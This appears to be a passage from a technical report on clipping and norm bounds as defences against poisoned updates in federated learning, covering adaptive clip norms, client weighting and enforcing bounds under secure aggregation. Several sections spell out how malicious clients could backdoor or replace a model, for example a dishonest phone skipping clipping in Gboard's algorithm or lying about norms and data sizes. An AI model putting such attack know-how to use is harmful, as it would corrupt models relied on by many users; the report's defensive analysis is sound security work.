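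Both experiments count strongly against Krum. The case against the trimmed mean depends on how much the clients differ and how many values the operator trims, since trimming nothing gives the ordinary average. In the second experiment, the trimmed mean discarded the two highest and two lowest of 100 values and lost nine points. Panda and colleagues combined every defence with clipping, which by itself lowered the result by two points, so trimming accounts for about seven of the nine. An operator with fairly similar clients and no need for secure aggregation or differential privacy could reasonably prefer a trimmed mean.

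### Bugs and corrupted updates

Broken phones and software bugs can produce faulty updates. A server often can't tell these from malicious ones, so it applies the same norm bound to both. This is the reason for the clipping defaults in Google's TensorFlow Federated library.

Protection against one broken phone is a good reason to prefer a norm bound to a plain average, but not to a median, which would handle that case at least as well. Clipping also misses some common faults. If one entry of an update is "not a number", the result of an invalid calculation such as zero divided by zero, scaling leaves it unchanged and the average becomes invalid too, so the server has to discard such updates separately. If a faulty software release affects every phone, clipping shortens the bad updates, but there are no good ones to outweigh them.

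### What the theory guarantees

Shejwalkar and colleagues' comparison also contains the main argument against the norm bound. They list convergence proofs for the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Multi-Krum, but list the norm bound's theoretical robustness as "Not established".

The norm bound does guarantee that a fraction δ of malicious clients can push the average by at most δC. Theorists usually want more than this. They want the error to be small whenever the honest clients agree with one another, however long their updates are. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, use a standard definition. A rule is robust to f bad clients out of n if there is a number κ such that, for every possible set of updates,

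‖output − honest average‖² ≤ κ × (mean squared distance of the honest updates from their average)

If the honest clients all send the same update, the right-hand side is zero, so the rule has to return exactly that update. A clipped average doesn't meet this requirement, because if all honest clients send zero and the f bad ones send the same vector of length C, the result is off by fC/n.

Adding a fixed clip can make a rule that satisfies the definition stop satisfying it. If all honest clients send the same update of length 2C, clipping halves each one, and the median of the clipped updates is half the correct value. Allouah and colleagues prove that no fixed C avoids this problem. In one of their experiments, with ten honest and three malicious clients whose data differed greatly, clipping at a fixed C before applying a robust rule stopped one attack but failed completely against another,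 in which the malicious clients trained on false labels.

The definition also shows how the alternatives differ. The formulas in *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) give a guaranteed κ, with one bad client in 100, of about 6 for Krum, 4 for the geometric median and 0.06 for the trimmed mean. No rule can get below 0.01. Krum's value stays near 6 however few bad clients there are, so its guarantee allows a large error even when nobody attacks, which is consistent with its poor accuracy in the table.

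Panda and colleagues do prove a limit on how far attackers can drag a model over a whole training run, and it covers clipped averaging. The limit is the most that attackers can add in one round, multiplied by

L × (1 + dc)^L

where L is the sum of the learning rates over all rounds and c measures how strongly the gradient reacts to changes in the model. With d = 2.4 million, L = 2 and c = 1/4, their value for a single-layer network, the factor is about 7 × 10^11. They acknowledge that the bound may not be tight, and at this size it tells an operator nothing useful.

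### Centred clipping

Centred clipping, which limits each update's distance from a reference point v instead of its length, does come with a guarantee. By default, v starts at the previous round's result. *Learning from History* proves that after l passes the expected squared distance between v and the honest average is at most

3 × (9.7δ)^l × (the expected squared distance at the start) + 4000 × δ × ρ²

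where ρ² limits the expected squared distance between any two honest updates. The first term shrinks with each pass, quickly if 1% of clients are bad and hardly at all if 10% are. The second is what remains.

The proof assumes that at most 10% of clients are bad and that honest updates are independent draws from the same distribution, which is rarely true of updates from phones or hospitals. The constant in the error bound is also so large that, with 1% bad clients, the second term is 40ρ², which allows an error about six times the typical distance between two honest updates. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* does not try to optimise the constants, and the rule did much better in practice than the theorem guarantees. It performed best in almost all of the attack experiments on CIFAR10 with 25 clients.

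The clipping radius also has to suit the spread of the honest updates. The 2025 paper on Nesterov's momentum shows that a fixed radius breaks the guarantee in the same way as a fixed norm bound. If every honest client sends a zero update and the attackers send updates with a norm of half the radius, the server clips nothing and the error remains.

The method appeals to operators because a single pass is usually enough. The server can publish v, each client can clip its update around v, and secure aggregation can sum the results. The momentum that the paper adds to defend against slow attacks is harder to deploy, because each client has to keep its own running average. This suits banks but not phones that may take part only once. The paper also proves that no method can converge fully if the set of malicious clients keeps changing, and that rules without memory, including the median, the trimmed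 mean and Krum, can't either. The "convergence" entries for these rules in the comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues are therefore weaker guarantees than they appear.

*Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) uses a separate reference point for each client. A client clips the change in its gradient estimate since its last message, so clipping causes no error once the changes are small enough. This method also depends on clients taking part in more than one round.

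### Adaptive Robust Clipping

Allouah and colleagues let the updates themselves determine the clip norm. Their method, Adaptive Robust Clipping, sorts the updates by length and shortens the k longest to the length of the next one, where

k = 2 × (f/n) × (n − f), rounded down

With 100 clients, of which up to f = 10 may be bad, k is 18, so the server shortens the 18 longest updates to the length of the 19th longest. Since k is never smaller than f, at least one of the 19 longest updates is honest, so no update ends up longer than the longest honest one.

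The server then applies a robust rule such as the trimmed mean. If that rule satisfies the definition with some κ, the combination satisfies it with at most 3κ, so clipping preserves the guarantee but somewhat weakens the proven bound. Allouah and colleagues also prove an improvement when the proportion of attackers is close to the maximum any rule can tolerate, provided the honest gradients are small at the start of training.

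In the experiments, the benefit was large when clients' data varied a lot. With 16 honest clients and one attacker on CIFAR10, the trimmed mean's accuracy under the worst of five attacks rose from 40.7% to 60.5%, and the geometric median's rose from 16.0% to 60.0%. Accuracy without an attacker reached 70%.

These results concern small groups in which at least 6% of participants are malicious, hundreds of times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning on phones. In their simulations of large deployments, the plain norm bound protected about as well as more elaborate rules. Adaptive Robust Clipping also requires the operator to set f in advance and the server to see every client's norm, which ordinary secure aggregation prevents. The guarantee holds only if a robust rule follows the clipping, so it doesn't cover an operator who clips adaptively and then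 averages.

Clipping has one theoretical advantage over rules that follow the majority, which is that it still limits the damage when most clients in a round are malicious. This may happen by chance if the server picks only a few clients at random, and a median or Krum will then return whatever the attackers want. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) tests an attack in which malicious clients wait for such a round and then try to push the model back to its starting point. With 5 malicious clients out of 20, none of the robust rules tested withstood the attack without clipping, but training succeeded with it. The advantage matters for organisations that train in small random groups, but a malicious majority is practically impossible in a round of 6,500 phones drawn from a population in which one in 10,000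 is malicious.

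## How to choose the bound

A smaller clip norm C restrains attackers more, because malicious clients can move the model by at most η × k × C / n in a round. It also shortens more of the honest updates, and training slows if C is much too small. As a compromise, operators usually set C near the length of a typical honest update. They have to measure that length, because a suitable C for one model can be wrong for another by a factor of fifty.

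### Why no value carries over

An update is the sum of a client's local training steps, and the length of each step is the client learning rate times the length of the gradient. Suppose a client takes ten steps at a learning rate of 0.1 and every gradient has length 2, so each step has length 0.2. The update has length 2 if the steps all point the same way, and about 0.2 × √10, or 0.63, if their directions are unrelated. Doubling the learning rate roughly doubles both figures. The length also depends on the amount of data, since a client with more data usually takes more steps, and on the model, since different models have different gradients.

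Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping*, measured the effect on six public tasks, with 100 clients per round. Each range in the table runs from the lowest 10th percentile of update lengths during training to the highest 90th percentile. The last column gives the fixed clip norm that worked best with as much privacy noise as the task could tolerate.

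| Task | Client learning rate | Range of update lengths | Best fixed clip norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs | 0.1 | 0.75–2.2 | 0.98 |
| Recognising handwritten characters | 0.032 | 0.28–0.85 | 0.37 |
| Compressing and redrawing handwritten characters | 3.2 | 0.22–0.95 | 0.32 |
| Predicting the next character in Shakespeare | 1.0 | 0.25–3.6 | 0.95 |
| Predicting the next word on Stack Overflow | 0.18 | 0.30–1.6 | 0.30 |
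| Predicting the tags of Stack Overflow posts | 320 | 16–135 | 16 |

The last two tasks use data from the same 342,000 users of a programming forum, but their best clip norms are 0.30 and 16. Even within its keyboard product, Google used a clip norm of 0.8 for its 2020 Spanish model and later settled on 5 for a British English one.

### Measuring honest updates

The measurement of update length has to come from a trial with the same model, client learning rate and number of local passes as the real run. Andrew and colleagues used an adaptive method to find the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles of update length, then tried only five fixed clip norms within that range. Without the measurement, they would have needed to try nearly four times as many clip norms per task to search as finely.

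If the trial uses live clients, some of them may be malicious, so the median is a safer summary than the average.

In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) set the radius for centred clipping in simulated collaborations of four to six hospitals. The starting value was the median distance of honest updates from the previous round's result. Malkani replaced it only if another radius improved accuracy on held-out data by more than half a percentage point. This gave a radius of 0.03 for heart disease and breast cancer survival, and 1 for skin lesions.

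### A fixed bound becomes loose

Honest updates usually shrink during training because the gradients get smaller as the model converges, and many operators also lower the client learning rate on a schedule. A fixed C that was tight at the start therefore lets an attacker send updates that are increasingly large relative to honest ones.

Panda and colleagues describe this as a weakness of federated averaging, in which clients apply the learning rate before clipping. Suppose the client learning rate falls from 0.1 to 0.001. An honest update of length 1 shrinks to about 0.01, but if C is still 1, the attacker can send an update 100 times as long. In a round of 100 clients, that one update is longer than the sum of the other 99, even if they all point the same way.

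They multiply the bound by the learning rate in every round, so that both shrink together. When they applied this before a trimmed mean, the success rate of a targeted attack fell from 100% to 81.4%. The change takes one line of code, but the gain is modest. The schedule also corrects for only one of the two causes, the falling learning rate, and not for shrinking gradients.

The operator can avoid this problem by lowering the server learning rate η instead, because the server multiplies every client's contribution by η, including the attacker's.

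### Following a quantile

An adaptive bound handles both causes by tracking the lengths themselves. In the method of Andrew and colleagues, the operator picks a target share γ of updates that should fall within the bound. With γ = 0.5, C follows the median length. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The server sends out the current C along with the model.
2. Each client trains, and reports 1 if its update has length at most C and 0 if it is longer.
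3. The client clips its update to C and sends it.
4. The server averages the reports to get the share of updates within the bound.
5. The server adjusts the bound for the next round:

new C = C × exp(−rate × (reported share − target share))

Suppose C = 1, the target is 0.5 and the rate is 0.2. If only 10% of clients report an update within the bound, C is below the median update norm. The exponent is −0.2 × (0.1 − 0.5) = 0.08, so C rises to e^0.08 ≈ 1.083. C keeps growing by a few per cent per round until about half the updates fit within it and the exponent is close to zero.

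The rule is a form of gradient descent. Each client has a loss that grows at a rate of 1 − γ as C rises above the client's update length and at a rate of γ as C falls below it. The average loss is smallest when C is the γ quantile of the update lengths, and its slope is the reported share minus the target share. Andrew and colleagues multiply C by a factor instead of adding a fixed step because the right value may be several orders of magnitude away. Adding a fixed step could take very long, or overshoot and make C negative.

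"Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping" recommends starting the bound, C, at a low value, and uses 0.1 in all its experiments. If every update exceeds the bound, C grows tenfold every 23 rounds, so it soon recovers from a low start. A high start is worse when the server adds privacy noise, because the noise is proportional to C and may ruin the model before C comes down.

The server needs only the sum of the ones and zeros, not the individual norms, so the method works with secure aggregation. For differential privacy, the server also adds noise to that sum, since even a single bit reveals something about a client's data. The recommended noise has a standard deviation of one-twentieth of the number of clients, which puts the reported share within 0.1 of the true share about 95% of the time. With 100 clients and an overall noise multiplier of 1, the updates then need only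 0.5% more noise to keep the same privacy guarantee.

A server that can see individual norms can set the bound more simply. *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (2026) uses the median norm of one round's updates as the bound for the next. This bound follows changes in the norms faster than the gradual rule does, but it fluctuates more when rounds have few clients.

### How well the median works

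Andrew and colleagues first tested adaptive clipping without noise, which is the case closest to a pure defence. After they retuned the server learning rate, clipping improved the results on three of the six tasks compared with no clipping. It made them slightly worse on Shakespeare and on the Stack Overflow tags. (The section on accuracy takes up the bias behind such losses.)

They then added noise and compared clipping at the median with the best fixed clip norm for each task, over 20 runs each. The fixed value had an unfair advantage, because they picked it after seeing how all the candidates performed. Clipping at the median still did better on photographs, redrawing characters and Shakespeare, and about equally well on handwriting recognition and next-word prediction.

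The exception was the tag task, where a fixed clip norm of 16 worked best. That was the smallest value tested, so the task seems to do best with very aggressive clipping. It was also unusually sensitive to the norm, with the validation score falling from 55.1 at 16 to 51.8 at the next candidate, 27.3. An operator with such a task would do better to try a few lower quantiles than to search for a fixed norm from scratch.

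*An Adaptive Gradient Clipping and Noise Injection Mechanism* (2026) illustrates why adaptation helps most when there is noise. The method clips the gradients of individual training examples at their median length, which dropped quickly as training converged. The noise dropped with it, and training took 1,135 rounds, compared with 1,218 without adaptation and 1,041 without privacy protection. An operator who adds no noise doesn't get this benefit and has to justify an adaptive bound by its effect on attackers.

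### Gboard's experience

Google tried the quantile method on its keyboard models but mostly went back to fixed bounds, because the correlated noise in DP-FTRL requires a constant bound C. Xu and colleagues worked around this by updating the estimate every round but applying it only when they restarted the noise process, at round 128 and every 1,024 rounds after that. The restarts complicated the privacy accounting and slightly weakened the guarantee.

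Adaptive clipping failed with the German next-word model, and training made no progress in the first 1,000 rounds. Large noise early in training was probably the cause, since Xu and colleagues started the British English model from a small clip norm to avoid such noise. The long gaps between restarts may have made the problem worse, because a bad value that took effect at round 128 would have stayed until round 1,152.

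Training went better for the British English model, which used 6,500 phones per round and a target quantile of 0.5. It learned slowly at first because the bound started low, but its accuracy eventually caught up. Once the estimated median settled, the engineers could fix C at 5. They found that a fixed bound generally gave comparable or slightly better models and was more reliable in large rounds. They still recommend using the quantile method to find the value to fix, because the right clip norm varies widely between tasks.

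In later work at Google, McMahan, Xu and Zhang (2024) tested four production keyboard models with a newer way of correlating the noise. Their algorithm, described in *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice*, also takes the clip norm as a constant.

Google's preference for a fixed bound is weaker evidence that an operator who adds no noise should use one, because the privacy noise causes both the restarts and the danger of a high starting value. Without it, an adaptive bound is easy to run, and the operator doesn't have to guess how fast honest updates will shrink.

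### Defaults in TensorFlow Federated

TensorFlow Federated uses the quantile method for the clipping and zeroing thresholds described earlier, and for a third limit that secure aggregation needs. The TensorFlow tutorial gives these settings:

| Limit | Quantity it tracks | Starting estimate | Target share | Rate | Resulting threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Length of the update | 1 | 0.80 | 0.2 | The estimate |
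| Zeroing | Largest single entry | 10 | 0.98 | 2.3 | 2 × the estimate + 1 |
| Range for secure aggregation | Largest single entry, after weighting | 50 | 0.95 | 1 | 2 × the estimate |

Only the first limits the length of the update. The third keeps values within the range that secure aggregation can handle, and it should rarely change an update.

The zeroing threshold reacts much faster than the clip norm. If every update exceeds the estimate, the estimate grows almost tenfold in one round. The threshold is far too loose to stop an attacker. Because of the added 1, it can never fall below 1, however small honest updates become. In a model with 2.4 million parameters, an update whose entries all equal 1 has a length of about 1,550 and would still pass. The library zeroes first and clips afterwards, so the clip norm has to limit this update.

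A target quantile of 0.8 gives a looser bound than the median. The developers report that the exact quantile does not matter much if the operator tunes the learning rates, but a very low quantile may require a higher server learning rate.

The target also affects how quickly the bound can tighten. If the client learning rate drops tenfold, every update fits within the old bound and the reported share is 1. With a target of 0.5 and an adaptation rate of 0.2, C then shrinks by about 10% per round and takes about 23 rounds to fall tenfold, while a target of 0.8 slows this to 4% per round and about 58 rounds. An operator who lowers the learning rate in large steps should therefore scale C down at the same time, as Panda and colleagues suggest, and let the quantile rule make any remaining correction.

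### Multiples of the median

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021), a system for enforcing norm bounds on encrypted updates, sets C to a multiple of the median update length, in this case 1.5. This bound is easy to interpret because no attacker can send an update more than one and a half times as long as a typical one.

Their experiments also show that a wide range of bounds can work. They attacked a digit classifier and a photograph classifier with backdoors on common inputs, using one malicious client in every round. Fixed bounds of 10 for the digits and 30 for the photographs were loose enough for an attacker to exploit, while bounds of 0.1 and 1, respectively, slowed learning unnecessarily. Bounds of 1 for the digits and 5 for the photographs stopped the attack with little loss of accuracy. The adaptive bound, with a multiple of 1.5, also stopped the attack without slowing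 training. It ranged from 0.24 to 0.86 for the digits and from 1.96 to 2.81 for the photographs. For the digits, the fixed bound of 1 was about four times the smallest adaptive bound.

Lycklama and colleagues decide against using the median itself as the bound because it would discard half the updates. This happens only if the server rejects updates that exceed the bound. If the server clips them instead, the results of Andrew and colleagues suggest that the median is a reasonable choice, provided the operator adjusts the server learning rate.

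*Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning*, from December 2025, first filters out suspicious updates, then shrinks any remaining update longer than the round's median to the length of the shortest update. With lengths of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the median is 3, so the updates of length 4 and 10 shrink to 1 and the others stay as they are. The reasoning is that if most clients are honest, the median probably belongs to an honest one, and that an attacker's update cut only to the median would still be longer than those of many honest clients.

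Scaling every update above the median norm down to the minimum norm severely weakens a clumsy attacker's update, but an attacker who can guess the median can stay just below it and avoid being scaled. A single client can also set the minimum. If an attacker sends an update of almost zero length, every update above the median shrinks to almost nothing, and most of those come from honest clients. An operator who wants to use this rule could replace the minimum with a low percentile.

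An operator should not assume that some value of C will stop every attack. In the experiments in *Hammer and Anvil*, a single malicious client that scaled its update to the bound planted its backdoor at every value of C that still let the model learn. A later section covers which backdoors a norm bound can stop.

### Tuning with the learning rates

Clipping makes the average update shorter, and operators often raise the server learning rate (η) to compensate. Andrew and colleagues tried increases of up to tenfold. For a given clipping bound (C), a higher learning rate also raises the limit on an attacker's influence, which is proportional to η × C.

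In the extreme case where every update is longer than C, halving C halves the average, and doubling the server learning rate η restores it. The model then takes the same steps as before, and the attacker's limit is unchanged. Any privacy noise also has the same effect, because it is proportional to C. This probably explains why Xu and colleagues found the exact clip norm relatively unimportant when they tuned it together with η. An operator who reports a tighter bound should therefore also say whether and how η changed.

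The client learning rate matters as well, because it determines how long honest updates are in the first place. Andrew and colleagues recommend switching on clipping at the median before tuning anything else. Their procedure uses public data that resembles the private data:

1. With about 100 clients per round and very little noise, search for the best client and server learning rates.
2. Keep those rates and increase the noise multiplier until the model starts to get worse.
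3. For the real run, increase the number of clients and the noise multiplier by the same factor until the privacy guarantee is strong enough.

An operator who wants only the defence can stop after the first step and leave out the noise. It is then worth repeating the same search with a simulated attacker, because accuracy on clean data does not reveal a loose bound. Without noise, a C of 1,000 may give an excellent model and no protection, whereas with privacy noise somebody will notice too large a C because it hurts the model.

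### Watching what the server clips

With a fixed bound, the most useful number to monitor is the share of updates that exceed C. If it falls towards zero during training, honest updates have shrunk and the bound has become loose. If it approaches 100%, C mostly acts as a hidden cut in the learning rate. An adaptive bound keeps the share near its target, so C itself is more useful to monitor. Honest updates normally shrink late in training, so a C that keeps rising then is worth investigating.

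The share does not show which clients lose influence. On the heart disease data in Malkani's hospital simulations, centred clipping with equal weights reduced the smallest hospital's influence most, to 64% of an equal share. On the skin lesion data, it reduced the largest centre's influence most, to 83%. The reduction depended on how far a hospital's updates lay from the others, which size predicted poorly. An operator who can see individual updates should check whether the same honest clients exceed the bound in every round.

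### Clients that lie about their norms

An adaptive bound gives attackers a second target, because they can send false reports to move C. If a fraction p of clients always claim to exceed the bound, C settles where the honest share within the bound is

γ / (1 − p)

With a target of 0.5 and 10% liars, C settles at the 56th percentile of honest lengths instead of the 50th. Among phones, where a plausible share of liars is 0.1% or less, the shift is negligible. Lycklama and colleagues accept unverified length reports because a median tolerates up to half the inputs being malicious. However, as liars approach half of the clients, C approaches the length of the longest honest update.

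Higher quantiles are easier to manipulate. With TensorFlow Federated's target of 0.8, if 10% of clients falsely report that they exceed the bound, C rises to the 89th percentile of the honest clients' norms. If more than 20% do so, the share of clients reporting that they are within the bound can never reach the target, and C grows without limit. For the zeroing threshold, which has a target of 0.98, this happens above 2%. Attackers can also falsely claim to be within the bound, which lowers C and slows learning. With a target of 0.5, attackers must control half of the clients to drive C to zero.

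These figures assume that every report is a 0 or a 1. Under secure aggregation the server sees only the sum, so a client with altered software could send −1,000 and have as much effect as a thousand clients sending false reports. Either the protocol must limit the range of each report, or the operator can prevent this attack entirely by fixing C after a trial run. A ceiling on C, set at a few times the median from the trial, also limits the damage.

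### Weighting after clipping

Weighting clients by data size after clipping makes their influence unequal again, however well the operator chose C. Clients report their own data sizes, and the server normally can't check them without seeing the data. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) presents an attack that uses false sizes. Reporting a false size would help even an attacker that couldn't scale its update.

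Weighting hospitals by data size can increase the damage from an attack even when they report their sizes truthfully. Malkani compared centred clipping with and without weights, measuring the damage by comparing each attacked run with a run that left out the attacking hospital. When the largest skin lesion centre, which held 53.4% of the training images, attacked, accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points with equal weights and 16.1 with weights based on data size. Weighting also increased the damage when the attacker held a minority of the data. When a region with 28.6% of the breast cancer patients attacked, the damage rose from 8.7 to 14.1 points on a measure of how well the model ranks patients by survival.

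Malkani advises keeping data sizes out of the robust step, though this lowers scores when every participant is honest. On skin lesions, centred clipping scored 49.4% with equal weights and 54.6% with weighting by data size. The difference was only 1.3 points for heart disease and 0.6 for breast cancer. Hospitals that know each other and can audit their patient numbers may reasonably keep the weights. An operator of a phone network can't check data sizes this way and should prefer equal weights. Andrew and colleagues also averaged without weights, but they did so to avoid estimating the total weight of a round.

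A cap on the weight is a workable compromise. If most clients have about 100 examples and the server counts no more than 200 for any client, one that lies about its count can at most roughly double its weight. TensorFlow Federated lets developers set this cap when they sum the weights under secure aggregation. The cap has to apply both to the weight that multiplies the update and to the total that the server divides by. Otherwise a client could claim a million examples, have its update multiplied by a million, and add only 200 to the divisor.

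## How to enforce the bound when updates are encrypted

Under secure aggregation the server can't measure or shorten individual updates, so each phone has to clip its own. A phone with altered software can skip that step. Google's published Gboard algorithm has this weakness, so it depends on attestation to keep altered phones out.

Cryptographers have built systems in which a client must prove that its update's norm is within the bound. The best add only a few per cent to the data a client sends, but they are research prototypes. Those that work with a single server would need many minutes of computing on each phone for a model the size of Gboard's. An operator that doesn't use secure aggregation avoids the problem because its server can clip each update it receives.

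### Why the server can't check

Secure aggregation disguises numbers with random masks that cancel out in the sum. Suppose two clients hold the numbers 3 and 5 and calculate modulo 100, so that 99 is followed by 0. They secretly agree on a random mask, 60. The first client adds the mask and sends 63. The second subtracts it and sends 45, because 5 − 60 = −55, which is 45 modulo 100. The server adds 63 and 45, gets 108, and reduces it to 8, the correct sum. Neither message alone reveals anything about the client's number.

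The masks also hide a dishonest client's value. If the first client replaces its 3 with 40, it sends 0 and the sum becomes 45. The server can't detect the change from that message, because an honest client is just as likely to send 0 as 63.

In real protocols, each phone shares masks with many others, and the server can repair the sum when phones drop out. Lycklama and colleagues point out that the original protocol guarantees privacy but not a correct result. A phone can also spoil the sum by using one mask on its update and reporting another, so a defence has to check the masks as well as the update's length.

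### Gboard's published algorithm

Xu and colleagues describe how phones prepared their updates for the two Gboard models that used secure aggregation. The phone carries out every step:

1. It clips the update to length C and multiplies it by a large constant s, so that rounding will lose little.
2. It rotates the update by flipping the signs of random entries and multiplying by a fixed matrix. The length stays the same, but it is now spread so evenly over the d entries that none is likely to exceed 2 × s × C × ln d / √d.
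3. It cuts any larger entry down to that value, called C∞.
4. It rounds each entry randomly up or down to a whole number, and tries again if this has made the update too long.
5. It adds C∞ to every entry to make them all positive, and reduces them modulo M = 2 × C∞ × n + 1.

M is just large enough that the sum of n honest updates never wraps around. The server reverses the shift, rotation and scaling on the sum. In the actual training runs, Google skipped step 3 and used a fairly large M, which kept the probability of a wraparound below 2 × 10^−27.

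Xu and colleagues state their privacy guarantee for "all well-behaved clients". That condition is reasonable for privacy, since a phone that skips the clipping mainly gives up its own protection, but a defence against poisoning is useful only when a client misbehaves.

Their algorithm without secure aggregation also clips on the phone, though the server could clip again there with almost no extra work. TensorFlow Federated's secure aggregator also clips before the cryptographic sum. Clipping on the phone should work against a faulty phone that still runs the clipping code, but not against an attacker who has removed that code.

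### How far a dishonest phone can go

Once a phone skips the clipping, the modulus is the only limit left. An honest phone uses at most C∞ in each entry, but M leaves room for n phones. A dishonest one can use nearly all of that room, about n × C∞ in every entry, minus a little for the honest updates. The length of such a vector is √d × n × C∞. After the server undoes the scaling, this comes to

2 × n × ln d × C

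With 6,500 phones (n) and 2.4 million parameters (d), the phone exceeds the clip norm by a factor of about 190,000. This is the product of n, which comes from the room M leaves for the other phones, and 2 × ln d, about 29, which comes from the safety margin in step 2. An M larger than the formula gives would leave even more room.

The attacker reaches the full factor only with a vector that has every rotated entry at its limit. If it pushes in a particular direction, such as towards a model it has prepared, the largest rotated entry reaches the limit before the others do, and the factor falls to roughly n × √(2 × ln d), or 35,000. The server tells each phone which signs to flip, so the attacker can calculate what to send.

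After the server divides the sum by n = 6,500, the dishonest phone has moved the round's average by about 5C in a direction of its choice, whereas a clipped update would have moved it by at most C/6,500. With the clip norm that Google settled on for British English, C = 5, the shift is 27 instead of less than 0.001. The phone can therefore replace the model in one round with any target model within that distance, which is the attack norm-bounding is supposed to prevent.

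### Attestation

Attestation adds almost no overhead, since the server only has to check a token. But the operator has to trust the maker of the phone's hardware and operating system, and assume that an attacker can't obtain a valid token for altered software.

Daly and colleagues are cautious about how much such checks establish. They write that verifying which code runs on a device was "possible but difficult" in 2017–2020 and remained so in 2021–2024. Their table lists mutual attestation, in which phones and servers verify each other's software, as a goal for 2025 onwards.

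Attestation is a weak way to enforce a norm bound. The bound is supposed to limit the damage from a client that has got past the other defences, but if attestation is the only guarantee that phones clip their updates, a phone that defeats attestation also escapes the bound.

An attacker needs only a few phones that pass attestation while running altered software. Google trained its US English model with secure aggregation for 1,360 rounds. With 6,500 phones per round, that made about 8.8 million updates. If one phone in a million passed the check with altered software and took part as often as the others, altered phones would send about nine of those updates, and a single one is enough to replace the model. Attestation works much better alongside a bound that the server enforces, because a few altered phones can then do very little damage.

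Someone who feeds bad data to genuine software passes attestation but still has to clip, so the bound holds.

### A limit on each entry or on the whole length

Systems that check encrypted updates can enforce an L∞ bound or an L2 bound. The L∞ bound is simpler and limits the magnitude of each entry to some value B. The L2 bound limits the update's Euclidean length, and is the bound called C in the rest of this report.

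An L∞ bound is a poor substitute for an L2 bound in high dimension. An L∞ bound of B limits the size of each entry, so an update with d entries can have length up to √d × B. To admit every honest update of length C, including one with all its length in a single entry, the operator must set B = C. An attacker can then send an update of length √d × C, which is about 1,550 times C for a model with 2.4 million parameters. Setting B = C/√d keeps every accepted update within length C, but then an honest update of length C passes only if all its entries have the same size.

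Because Gboard's rotation spreads an honest update over all the entries, the operator could compromise by setting B to 2 × C × ln d / √d, which would hardly ever affect an honest phone. A proof that every rotated entry is within this limit would cut the attacker's maximum from 190,000 times C to 29 times C, and to about 5 times C in a direction chosen in advance. An L2 proof removes the remaining slack and, in the systems below, takes only a little more computing time.

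### RoFL

RoFL, the system by Lycklama and colleagues, adds commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to ordinary secure aggregation with one server. A commitment fixes a number without revealing it. A zero-knowledge proof lets the server verify that a statement about the number is true without learning anything else about the number.

For an entry w with mask r, the client sends the pair

(g^w × h^r, g^r)

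where g and h are public elements of a group in which it is practically impossible to work back from g^r to r. Multiplying the clients' pairs adds up the exponents. The server therefore gets g to the power of the summed entries, disguised by h to the power of the summed masks. The usual protocol then gives it the sum of the masks, and it removes the disguise. It still has to find an exponent, but the sum is a small whole number, so a search is quick, taking about 0.4 seconds for all 262,000 entries of a test model.

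The server uses the second half of the pair to catch clients that lie about their masks. It checks that the product of all the g^r values matches the sum of masks that the protocol reports, and abandons the round if it doesn't.

To prove an L∞ bound, the client shows that each committed entry lies in the permitted range. It uses Bulletproofs, a proof system that combines many such range proofs into a short one. For 262,000 eight-bit entries, the combined proof consists of 46 group elements, about 1.5 kilobytes.

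An L2 proof needs more care because the arithmetic is modular. Modulo 101, the vector (10, 1) has a squared length of 100 + 1 = 101, which wraps around to 0, so a long update can pass for a short one. RoFL's client therefore first proves that each entry is too small to cause a wraparound. It then commits to the square of each entry and proves that these squares are correct and that their sum is at most C².

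With 262,000 parameters, an L2 proof took the client 157 seconds on a cloud machine with 16 virtual processors and 514 seconds on a machine with two. The L∞ proof was only slightly faster, at 154 and 477 seconds. The client sent 75 megabytes for the L2 version and 51 for L∞, which is 72 and 48 times as much as it would send without encryption. Almost all of this data is commitments, because the client sends at least one for every entry in its update. The server needed about 20 seconds to check each client.

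Lycklama and colleagues offer a shortcut for each kind of bound. For L∞, the server can wait until the client has committed to its update, then ask for proofs about a random sample of entries. This cut the client's time from 154 seconds to 9. They assume that a harmful update exceeds the bound in at least 0.5% of its entries. The server then has to sample about 3,700 entries to keep the chance of missing such an update to at most one in 100 million.

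The assumption is doubtful. If an attacker enlarges one entry out of 262,000, a sample of 3,700 catches it only 1.4% of the time. Lycklama and colleagues reply that an attack through so few parameters would have to be incredibly sophisticated. But *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) criticises a similar system on the grounds that anyone can corrupt a model by changing a few entries, or even one, by a large amount. This is surely right for plain sabotage, since one enormous weight in the last layer of a keyboard model could make it suggest the same word every time. A backdoor that leaves the model's other behaviour intact would be harder to fit into a few entries.

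Sampling doesn't work for L2 bounds, because a single unchecked entry can make the sum of squares wrap around. Clients can instead save time by training fewer parameters. They adjust the model only within a random subspace, which preserves lengths but has far fewer dimensions. For a photograph classifier, this cut the number of trained parameters from 273,000 to 40,000 and the time per round from an estimated 2,250 seconds to 208, but accuracy fell from 85% to 82%.

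### ACORN and EIFFeL

ACORN, written mostly by Google researchers, addresses the bandwidth problem by having the client commit to the entire update at once. The commitment takes up 256 bits, however many entries the update has. The client sends the update itself masked, as in ordinary secure aggregation, and proves that the masked update and the commitment contain the same numbers and that those numbers satisfy the bound.

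The L2 proof uses Lagrange's theorem that every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares, together with the fact that no negative number is. To prove that an update's squared length is at most C², the client shows that C² minus the squared length is a sum of four squares. If C² is 25 and the squared length is 18, the difference is 7 = 4 + 1 + 1 + 1. If the squared length is 26, the difference is −1, which is not a sum of four squares. A separate, rougher proof rules out wraparounds in the arithmetic.

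Checking the masks is harder in ACORN than in RoFL because ACORN's clients calculate them from shared secrets, and proving every calculation would be impractical. Each client instead contributes a small part of a joint proof that all the masks add up to the total the server has recovered.

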